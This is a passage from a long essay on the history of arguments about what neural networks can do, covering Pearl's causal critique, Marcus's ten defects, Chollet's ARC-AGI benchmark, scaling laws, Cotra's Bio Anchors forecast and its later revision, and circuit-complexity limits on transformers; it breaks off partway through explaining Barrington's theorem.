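| | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Did not take it | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |

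The drug helps both groups, yet the patients who took it recovered less often overall. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, Pearl's method weights each group's recovery rate by that group's share of all patients. This gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% if everyone takes the drug and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% if nobody does.

If the records omit severity, a network can learn only the 58% and 72% figures. These correctly predict outcomes for patients treated in the usual way, but they are a bad basis for deciding whether to give the drug. A harmful drug given at random could produce exactly the same records, so a larger network or more records of this kind wouldn't help.

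Even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions open. Recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it could mean that the drug cures an extra 10% of patients and harms nobody, or that it cures 40% who would otherwise stay ill and stops 30% from recovering. Among treated patients who recovered, the drug caused one in seven recoveries in the first case and four in seven in the second.

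Pearl concluded that systems that work only by association "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting", though he was very impressed that curve fitting had solved so many problems. His test for the next step was a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and find new answers to open scientific questions.

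### Causal questions put to language models

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't confine a language model to association, because text contains the results of experiments and explanations of what caused what, as well as passive observations. A model that learns from a report of a drug trial has learned about an intervention without carrying one out. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post, adds that a learner can act and observe the consequences. For instance, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, simple systems that learn which action to choose, on the level of intervention.

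In an interview with Amstat News (2023), Pearl accepted the point about text, saying that "you can learn a lot of causal information from books". But he still thought in January 2026 that mathematical limits would keep language models from reaching AGI through more data and computing, according to a summary of Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and attributes any apparent causal reasoning in these models to regularities in their training data. That may be right, but if those regularities let the models answer new causal questions correctly, the models are not limited to association in practice.

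ChatGPT's first answers to causal questions surprised people who knew the theory. In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, a causality researcher recalled asking it whether smoking causes lung cancer, then whether lung cancer causes smoking. The researcher expected it to fail, but it got both right. It could have memorized those answers from its training data, so harder tests followed. *CLadder* (Jin et al., 2023) generated 10,000 questions from causal diagrams and calculated the answers mathematically. Language models of the time did very poorly on them.

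Later models do better, but their accuracy still falls on harder levels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages in *METER*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 93% of the questions about causes, 82% to 85% of those about interventions, and 72% to 77% of those about counterfactuals. These levels only loosely match Pearl's, since even the easiest questions are about what caused an event. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) also found the leading models far from perfect on open-ended counterfactual questions.

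*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Pearl's robot scientist. In its main test, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward has dropped, and an AI agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. The agent can adjust about 25 controls, whose causal roles are random, so it can't rely on what it has read about greenhouses. To pass, it must recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

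Combining several repairs now seems to be harder for these agents than learning from an intervention, so their failures don't look like simple confusion between correlation and causation. If we count only the repair, Astra succeeded 56% of the time when the correlation pointed in the wrong direction and 83% when it could reach a hidden cause through only one setting, but only 6% when two independent causes each needed a repair. These percentages are rough because there were just six systems of each kind.

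Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that models like GPT-4 refuted Pearl's critique of AI but that his causal theory remains valuable. This is about right. A hospital still can't learn the drug's effect from records that omit severity, but Pearl was wrong to treat that as a limit on what a network could learn from human writing or its own experiments.

### Marcus's ten defects

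The psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He didn't want researchers to abandon networks, but argued that they would need other techniques as well to reach AGI, especially the manipulation of symbols. His list has aged unevenly:

| Marcus's objection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Still true of initial training; less true of new tasks, which models can often learn from a few examples in a prompt |
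| Transfers poorly to new tasks | Mostly out of date for tasks in language and code |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Mostly out of date in practice |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Mostly out of date |
| Is opaque | Still true |
| Doesn't integrate well with prior knowledge | Partly true: models can use a textbook, but it's hard to guarantee that they will respect it |
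| Can't inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Partly true |
| Presumes a stable world | Partly true: a model can look up news, but its weights normally stay fixed after training |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Still true |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Still true where a product needs guarantees |

The objections that have lasted are mostly about reliability and efficiency, while objections about what networks could do have fared worse. For example, the geometry result of May 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are generally unable to draw open-ended inferences.

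Marcus's case for symbols goes back to an experiment in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. A person would copy 0111 (seven) as 0111, but the network tended to give 0110 (six). Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the last digit of every training number was 0, so the weights from that digit never changed. The network had also only been trained to output 0 as the last digit. A program with a variable doesn't have this problem, because the instruction "output x" works for any x.

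A network that uses the same weights for every digit can also solve the task, because the copying it learns for the other digits also applies to the last one. This small change to the architecture builds in the assumption that all positions work alike. Marcus was right that the original network lacked something important, but a separate system of symbols wasn't the only way to supply it.

### Do tools support Marcus?

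Many language models now write programs, run them in a code interpreter and read the results. Some write proofs for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Marcus claimed in 2025 that such systems had vindicated him because they combine neural networks with symbolic tools.

He has a good case if the question is about whole systems. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. The checker mattered because it could reject any mistaken proof with certainty, which a network couldn't do.

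But a year later, experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This supports Marcus's critics, who thought that networks themselves could learn to reason with symbols. Even when a model uses an interpreter, it has learned from training which program to write, and this is usually the difficult part. The interpreter contains no knowledge of the problem, so using one is also consistent with Sutton's advice.

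François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had anticipated some of this in 2017. In a passage that dmurfet quotes, he imagined networks that could use loops, sorting and long-term storage. He thought such systems would mostly not be differentiable, so backpropagation alone couldn't train them. A program's text isn't differentiable, because a letter can't change by a tiny amount. Developers can still use gradient descent to train a model that writes programs. They let the model write many, check which ones work, and use gradient descent to make the successful ones more likely.

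The best way to find out what the tools contribute is to test the same model without them. If it fails, the symbolic part was essential for that task. If it still succeeds, but more slowly or less reliably, the tool is more like a calculator than a missing part of intelligence.

### Chollet's test of learning

Chollet thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at a fixed task, so a high score doesn't show intelligence. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that can build new roads.

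He designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, around this definition. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids that illustrate an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and each has a different rule, so memorizing answers helps little.

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet reported that GPT-3 had scored 0% and that OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each scored 21%. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had done better. The programmer Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and testing them on the examples. Chollet inferred that a language model's performance depended only on how familiar a task was, and called this a limitation of all deep learning. He recommended combining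 networks with a search through programs. Less than two months later, OpenAI's o3 scored above 75%.

| Version | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Grid puzzles | 21% for o1-preview (2024); 76% for o3, or 88% with 172 times as much computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | Under 5% for the models tested at release; 85% for Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
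| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% for the leading models at release |

Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and guessed that it worked by searching through chains of thought, which would make it a kind of program search. If so, he could still hold that a single pass through a network isn't enough. But o3 was a successor to o1, which Knoop had listed among the approaches that couldn't beat the benchmark. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so its score wasn't a pure measure of how well it adapted to unfamiliar problems.

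Familiarity matters, though less than Chollet claimed. In 2024 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that o1 was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, but o1 still did better on the common versions.

The third benchmark tests whether a player can work out the goal by acting, which the grids did not test. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so slow learners score lower. Low scores at release are weak evidence of a lasting limit, because models also started near zero on the first two versions. But each new version has exposed a weakness that high scores on the previous one had hidden.

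### Which functions, from what data

Saying that a network "only fits functions" does not by itself rule out any ability. Solving an ARC puzzle is a function from the example grids and a test grid to an answer, so a fitted function might even learn a new rule from examples. A lookup table for every possible grid would be far too large to build, so a network that solves many unfamiliar puzzles must use a much more compact method.

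The optimists' term "program" is no more informative, because a program can be either a table of memorized answers or a method that works on any input. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent can produce such a table, but networks' performance on new images shows that it often finds something better than memorization.

The skeptics' claims were more useful when they specified the data and how far a network had to generalize beyond it. Marcus predicted that a network trained on even numbers would fail on odd ones. Anyone could check this, and a designer could then try to fix the failure. Pearl showed that a drug's effect can't be determined from records that omit the severity of the illness. The claim that "networks can't understand causes" is much harder to test than the prediction that an agent limited to 15 experiments will fail to repair a system with two independent faults.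 GPT-6 Astra almost always fails at this task, and the same test will show when a later model succeeds.

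## 2019 to 2026: Forecasts from scaling laws and the brain's computing power

In 2019, nobody could reliably predict how much better neural networks would fit their data as they grew. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere then found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Forecasters could now estimate how much compute general AI might need and ask when someone could afford it.

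### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for a model's loss, fitted to the results of many training runs. One common version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because what a writer will say next isn't always predictable. The last two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data.

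In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so for roughly the same cost DeepMind could train a network a quarter of that size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts these losses:

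Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Smaller network: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This is like raising the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 13.6% to 14.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller network, which they called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On exam questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in 2024 and got different constants, but their curve also predicts that Chinchilla does better than Gopher.

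In 2020, OpenAI researchers found curves of the same general shape for images, video and mathematics problems. This was better evidence of generality than the universal approximation theorem, because it concerned what networks learn in training and the resources this takes. But the formula predicts loss, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can write a working program.

### The scaling hypothesis

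Gwern Branwen drew a bold conclusion from these results in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in May 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, training ever larger versions on enough varied data will produce more sophisticated abilities, because those abilities help reduce the loss. On the rival view, researchers will still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and bigger computers will mainly help them search for those parts.

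His argument depends on what a model must learn to predict text better. Word frequencies and grammar account for most of the early improvement. After that, more and more of the remaining errors occur where prediction takes knowledge or reasoning. For example, a model can learn from grammar that a number follows "17 × 23 =", but to reliably predict the right number (here, 391) for problems it has never seen, it has to multiply. Such cases are rare in ordinary text, so a small drop in the average loss can reflect a large gain in ability.

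Branwen also used the brain as evidence, citing research that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. GPT-3 was more persuasive evidence. Its design was very similar to GPT-2's, but it had over 100 times as many weights and a new ability to pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen gave no date for AGI in the hypothesis itself, and to forecast one, a forecaster also needed a target, such as the brain's computing power.

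### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), is usually called Bio Anchors.

The main calculation has four steps:

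1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the reasoning: there are about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is worth about one operation.
2. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would be ten times less efficient, and so would need 10^16 operations per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.
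3. Existing networks suggested roughly one weight for every 30 operations per second, which gives about 3 × 10^14 weights.
4. Scaling laws relate the number of weights to the number of training samples. The training compute is then the operations per subjective second, times the length of a sample in subjective seconds, times the number of samples.

Cotra was least sure about the length of a sample, which she called the effective horizon. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting a word but years for running a company. For a horizon of about nine hours and 10^14 samples, the cost is

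10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

In this calculation, Cotra based the size of the network on the brain and used the measured behavior of artificial networks to estimate the computing power needed to train it. She chose the horizon by judgment. She didn't assume that the network would learn like a brain or be wired like one.

She considered three other anchors as well. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarizes her median estimates:

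| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Samples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with samples lasting years | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
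| Neural network, long horizon | Samples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The evolution figure is the product of 10^16 seconds, 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per second per animal, which treats the average animal as a roundworm. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural network anchors, 10% each on the evolution and genome anchors, and 5% on the lifetime anchor. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

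Cotra then estimated how much computation developers could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. She expected the price of an operation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. That limit would be about $500 billion in 2050 if the US economy grew by 3% a year. By then the price would have halved 12 times, so $500 billion would buy 2 × 10^32 operations. Better algorithms would have halved the number of operations needed ten times, making these as useful as 2 × 10^35 operations were in 2020, which is enough for the medium horizon but not the long one.

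Putting all this together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra had asked the wrong question. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Only the first follows a trend that anyone can graph. In his view, people can't infer how much computing power a differently designed machine will need from how much the brain uses, just as they can't infer how much electricity the first intelligent computer will use from the brain's 20 watts.

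He also argued that such estimates predictably come out too late, because the computing needed to build a mind keeps falling as knowledge accumulates and researchers look for shortcuts. A forecast of 2050 that assumes the methods of 2020 would therefore almost certainly be too late. Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky didn't think a steady rate could represent it. If better algorithms had only halved the computing needed every two to three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, because new methods can do things that old ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing.

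The Go example is a strong argument against treating all progress as reductions from a fixed estimate of the computing power required. It weakens Cotra's date less, because she meant the calculation partly as a loose upper bound. If developers found a cheaper method than training one enormous model, transformative AI would come sooner.

Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would get there early or researchers would replace it with something better. So far, deep learning has progressed quickly and nobody has replaced it. One of his examples was mixture-of-experts networks, which save computing by using only some of their weights for each token. He said he didn't expect the technique to go anywhere, though he admitted he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had. Many leading language models now use it, which counts against his guess but supports his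 broader claim that people keep finding methods that need less computing.

### Birds and planes

A more common objection to Bio Anchors was that brains are too complicated and poorly understood for their size to be a useful guide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, answered it in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021) by comparing AI with flight. A skeptic in the late 19th century could have pointed out that birds flap, repair their own wings, and soar in ways nobody understood. Someone who ignored all this and asked when engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have forecast the airplane well. Kokotajlo plotted the engines of the period and found that they reached this ratio at about the time the Wright brothers flew. He had guessed the relationship before collecting the data.

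Evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient brain even if a simple network ten times as large could do the same things. A brain that large would use too much energy, make birth more dangerous, and lengthen childhood, giving the animal more time to be eaten before it could breed. So the brain's complexity is very weak evidence that AI needs to be complicated. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who cites a property of the brain as an obstacle to AI must show both that AI needs that property and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

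His own example was learning from little data, which people do much better than networks. He thought someone could make a good case that this ability is necessary, because an AI that needs thousands of attempts can't learn to run a company by running companies. Anyone making that case would also have to show that larger networks won't improve enough, which is a question for experiments rather than biology.

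Flight is a single example, and he called it weak evidence for his claim that brain-sized computing power is roughly enough. He later found that another of his examples, an aircraft that stays stable because its weight hangs low, relied on a physics mistake. He said the error made him take the possibility of missing insights somewhat more seriously. The mistake doesn't affect his criticism of the skeptics, which requires only that nature's solution isn't the only one.

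### Does the brain use backpropagation?

The strongest biological objection concerns learning. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, argued in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation. In the small XOR network, for example, the correction to the weight from x1 to h2 depends on v, the weight from h2 to the output. In the brain, information about the strength of a later synapse would have to travel back to an earlier one, but neurons send their signals in one direction. Hebbian learning, an older theory, avoids this problem because a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. But it doesn't specify how an early connection should change to reduce an error at the output.

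In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn simple tasks even if backpropagation sends errors backward through fixed random weights instead of the true ones. In the XOR example, replacing v = −1 with −0.3 changes the slope for the earlier weight from −0.5 to −0.15, so the correction is smaller but in the right direction. A random weight with the wrong sign would initially push the earlier weight the wrong way, but during training the forward weights tend to roughly align with the random ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap, found that this method and others meant to be biologically plausible did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

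Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the cortex might approximate backpropagation by using its many feedback connections to shift neurons' activity toward better values. There is still no direct proof of this. If the cortex does learn this way, the brain is evidence that this kind of learning can produce general intelligence. Otherwise, artificial networks might lack something important that the brain has, or they might have a better way of learning.

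By 2023 Hinton took the last possibility seriously. He suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, pointing out that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. But language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million. Backpropagation seems very good at storing knowledge in a limited number of weights, but people learn more from each example.

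How the brain learns affects only parts of Cotra's forecast. Her neural network anchors use training compute measured on networks that learn by backpropagation, so they don't require the brain to learn the same way. The lifetime anchor does depend on how the brain learns, because it assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. By a rough calculation from the growth rates below, the largest training runs passed this anchor's median, 10^28 operations at 2020 efficiency, in about 2024. They didn't produce anything comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that Cotra was right to give this anchor a weight of only 5%.

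### What happened to the forecast

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040. By early 2026, a median around 2050 looked far too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to find the mistake. He drew on John Crox's analysis, which compared Cotra's assumptions, and those Tom Davidson made in a later version of the model, with data collected by Epoch AI.

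The analysis uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some starting date. If developers have twice as much computing, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same result, effective compute has quadrupled.

| | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
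| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.) Cotra was close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend, which was impressive for 2020. She left out the trend toward longer training runs, but her larger error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Over six years, algorithms become about five times as efficient if they improve 1.3 times a year, and over 700 times as efficient if they improve 3.0 times a year.

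Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At a constant rate of growth g, the time needed to cover it is

years = 12 / log10(g)

This gives about 22 years when g is 3.6 and about 12 years when g is 10.7, which moves the date from roughly 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would give 13 years, and correcting only the figure for computing would give 18. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Her assumptions for those years imply combined growth of about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the same total growth takes about 30 years.

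The calculation assumes constant growth, which may not hold. Spending on training can't keep multiplying for decades, because it would exceed the size of the economy. But AI that helps with research could speed growth up. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, which allows for both effects, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only when he also added a new estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate.

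Cotra had mostly relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that image networks in 2019 could classify photographs as well as AlexNet had in 2012 with 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could test improvements directly on a model that didn't exist yet. But researchers tend to make faster progress on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where they have already found most of the savings. Even Hernandez and Brown's rate, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, would have been far too low an estimate.

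Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than the model did. He also objected that it used single values for such rates instead of a range. Using a range would probably have given a date before 2031 a probability of more than 10%.

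By contrast, even large changes to the biological part mattered less. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten reported that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 when Alexander shifted weight between the anchors, cut the spending limit by a factor of ten and changed several other assumptions. If the brain needs ten times as many operations as Cotra thought, the network also needs ten times as many weights, and therefore more training samples. If the number of samples grows in proportion to the weights, training compute rises by a factor of 100. This moves the date by about three and a half years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and by about two years at 10.7 times a year.

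The target has not had a real test. Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations gives about 5 × 10^29, in 2020 terms. At that rate, developers would reach the short-horizon median of 10^32 in a little over two more years and the medium-horizon median in about five. Alexander writes that the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, which is a reasonable impression but doesn't confirm the estimate.

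### The record since 2025

The most recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared dated forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

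Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They had scored 94% by September.

These forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected burst of progress could make almost all of them look too slow. In 2025, forecasts had moved to later dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on *AI 2027*, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI programmer slipped to late 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's to early 2032. They updated their forecast in April 2026, after the length of software tasks that AI could complete had begun doubling about every four months.

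The evaluator METR measures that length as a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach about seven hours by November 2026.

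Instead, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed, but that change is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A 50% chance of success is too low for many jobs.

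Even people who follow these measurements closely were surprised. Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions on January 14, 2026. By March 5, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change, from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be faster.

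The trend in loss also changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published how well its successive base models, which are trained only to predict text, predict the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that these models' loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

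A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown. With Hoffmann's constants, each tenfold increase in the number of weights removes 54% of the remaining loss caused by limited model size, so the first tenfold increase reduces the loss more than twice as much as the next. But the constants describe one architecture, one training method and one kind of data. If researchers improve these, the whole curve shifts down, and loss can fall faster than the old formula predicts. Some of the drop could also come from training on more material that resembles OpenAI's code, which would help less with other subjects.

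### Misreading networks or misjudging the pace

Bio Anchors is the clearest example of a forecast that misjudged the pace. Cotra accepted that a scaled-up network could transform the world, but her median date for this was about 20 years later than most forecasters' is now. Replacing her growth rates removes most of the difference without changing her view of what a network is. She forecast spending well, so her main error was underestimating how quickly researchers would improve their methods. Todd made a similar error with FrontierMath. He correctly assumed that all the main sources of progress would keep working, but his numerical forecast was far too low.

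Misjudged investment seems more important for people outside the field. When the superforecasters estimated revenue, they misjudged how quickly customers would pay for AI, and that revenue helps fund larger training runs. Their error is little evidence of how they thought networks worked.

Yudkowsky's doubts before GPT-4 and Chollet's before o3 are evidence that people have also misjudged networks. Their doubts were about what networks could learn, so correcting a growth rate would not have fixed them.

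Surveys are harder to interpret. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was about 2061. When they asked when machines could do every job, the median answer was more than 70 years later. The questions are so similar that the researchers can't have based their answers on a careful estimate of either the abilities of networks or the growth of computing.

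Cotra may have made a smaller mistake about networks too. She put nearly half her weight on the medium and long horizons, where a model has to learn from samples lasting hours or years. Language models do most of their training on predicting the next token, yet the best of them can now complete some tasks that take people more than a day. This suggests that models can learn much of what long tasks require from short ones, a possibility she had discussed. Using only the short horizon instead of the medium one would have cut the computing requirement by a factor of 300, a difference of about four and a half years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, while correcting the growth rate makes a difference of about ten years.

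## 2017 to 2026: What the transformer architecture cannot do, and how much architecture matters

A network's loss can keep falling while some tasks remain impossible for it, as parity was for Rosenblatt's perceptron. Researchers have looked for similar limits on the transformer, and the best-known one concerns tasks whose steps must be done in order.

### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at the same time, one layer after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a single pass takes 96 rounds of calculation whether the text has 20 tokens or 2,000. A longer text requires more calculation in each round.

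Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about threshold circuits. A threshold gate takes yes-or-no inputs and checks whether the number of 1s reaches some fixed value, much like a perceptron unit with equal weights. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. In outline, the argument has four steps:

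1. For a text of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has a length in proportion to log n. With 1,000 tokens, this might be 20 bits.
2. A lookup table can replace any calculation on such a number. A 20-bit number has about a million possible values, which is 1,000². In general, the table grows only as a power of n, and a circuit of fixed depth can read it.
3. Attention also has to add up contributions from as many as n tokens. Threshold gates can do this in a fixed number of layers because they can count, as in the two-layer network for parity.
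4. Each layer of the transformer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is fixed too, so the depth of the whole circuit doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The assumption allows more precision than real transformers have, since they use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far higher than is practical. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine relied on unlimited precision, as Siegelmann and Sontag's proof for recurrent networks did.

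Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel architecture has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. Transformers are practical to train on vast amounts of text because a graphics processor can work on all the tokens at once. If they are right, the parallelism that allowed transformers to grow so large also restricts what they can compute in one pass.

### Five shuffled cups

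State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a list of changes. For example, five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object, and someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups. The task is to work out where every object ends up. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) treats this shell game as one of the hardest kinds of state tracking. Following a chess game in certain notations is equally hard.

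With only two cups, the objects are back in their original places whenever the number of swaps is even, so the task is parity, which threshold gates can compute by counting. With three or more cups, the order of the swaps also matters. A circuit of fixed depth can still do the task for three or four cups by counting in several stages, but nobody knows how to build such a circuit for five.

Combining the swaps in pairs, like the inputs to the tree of XOR networks, is faster than following them one by one. It reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. This places the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows logarithmically with the length of the input. It is an open question whether some fixed number of rounds could be enough for every length.

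David Barrington gave the main reason to doubt it in 1989, when he proved that shuffling five objects can carry out any calculation in NC1. Let shuffle a move objects around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let shuffle b move them around 1→3→5→4→2→1. Now perform these four steps:

- if statement A is true, do a
- if statement B is true, do b
- if A is true, undo a
- if B is true, undo b

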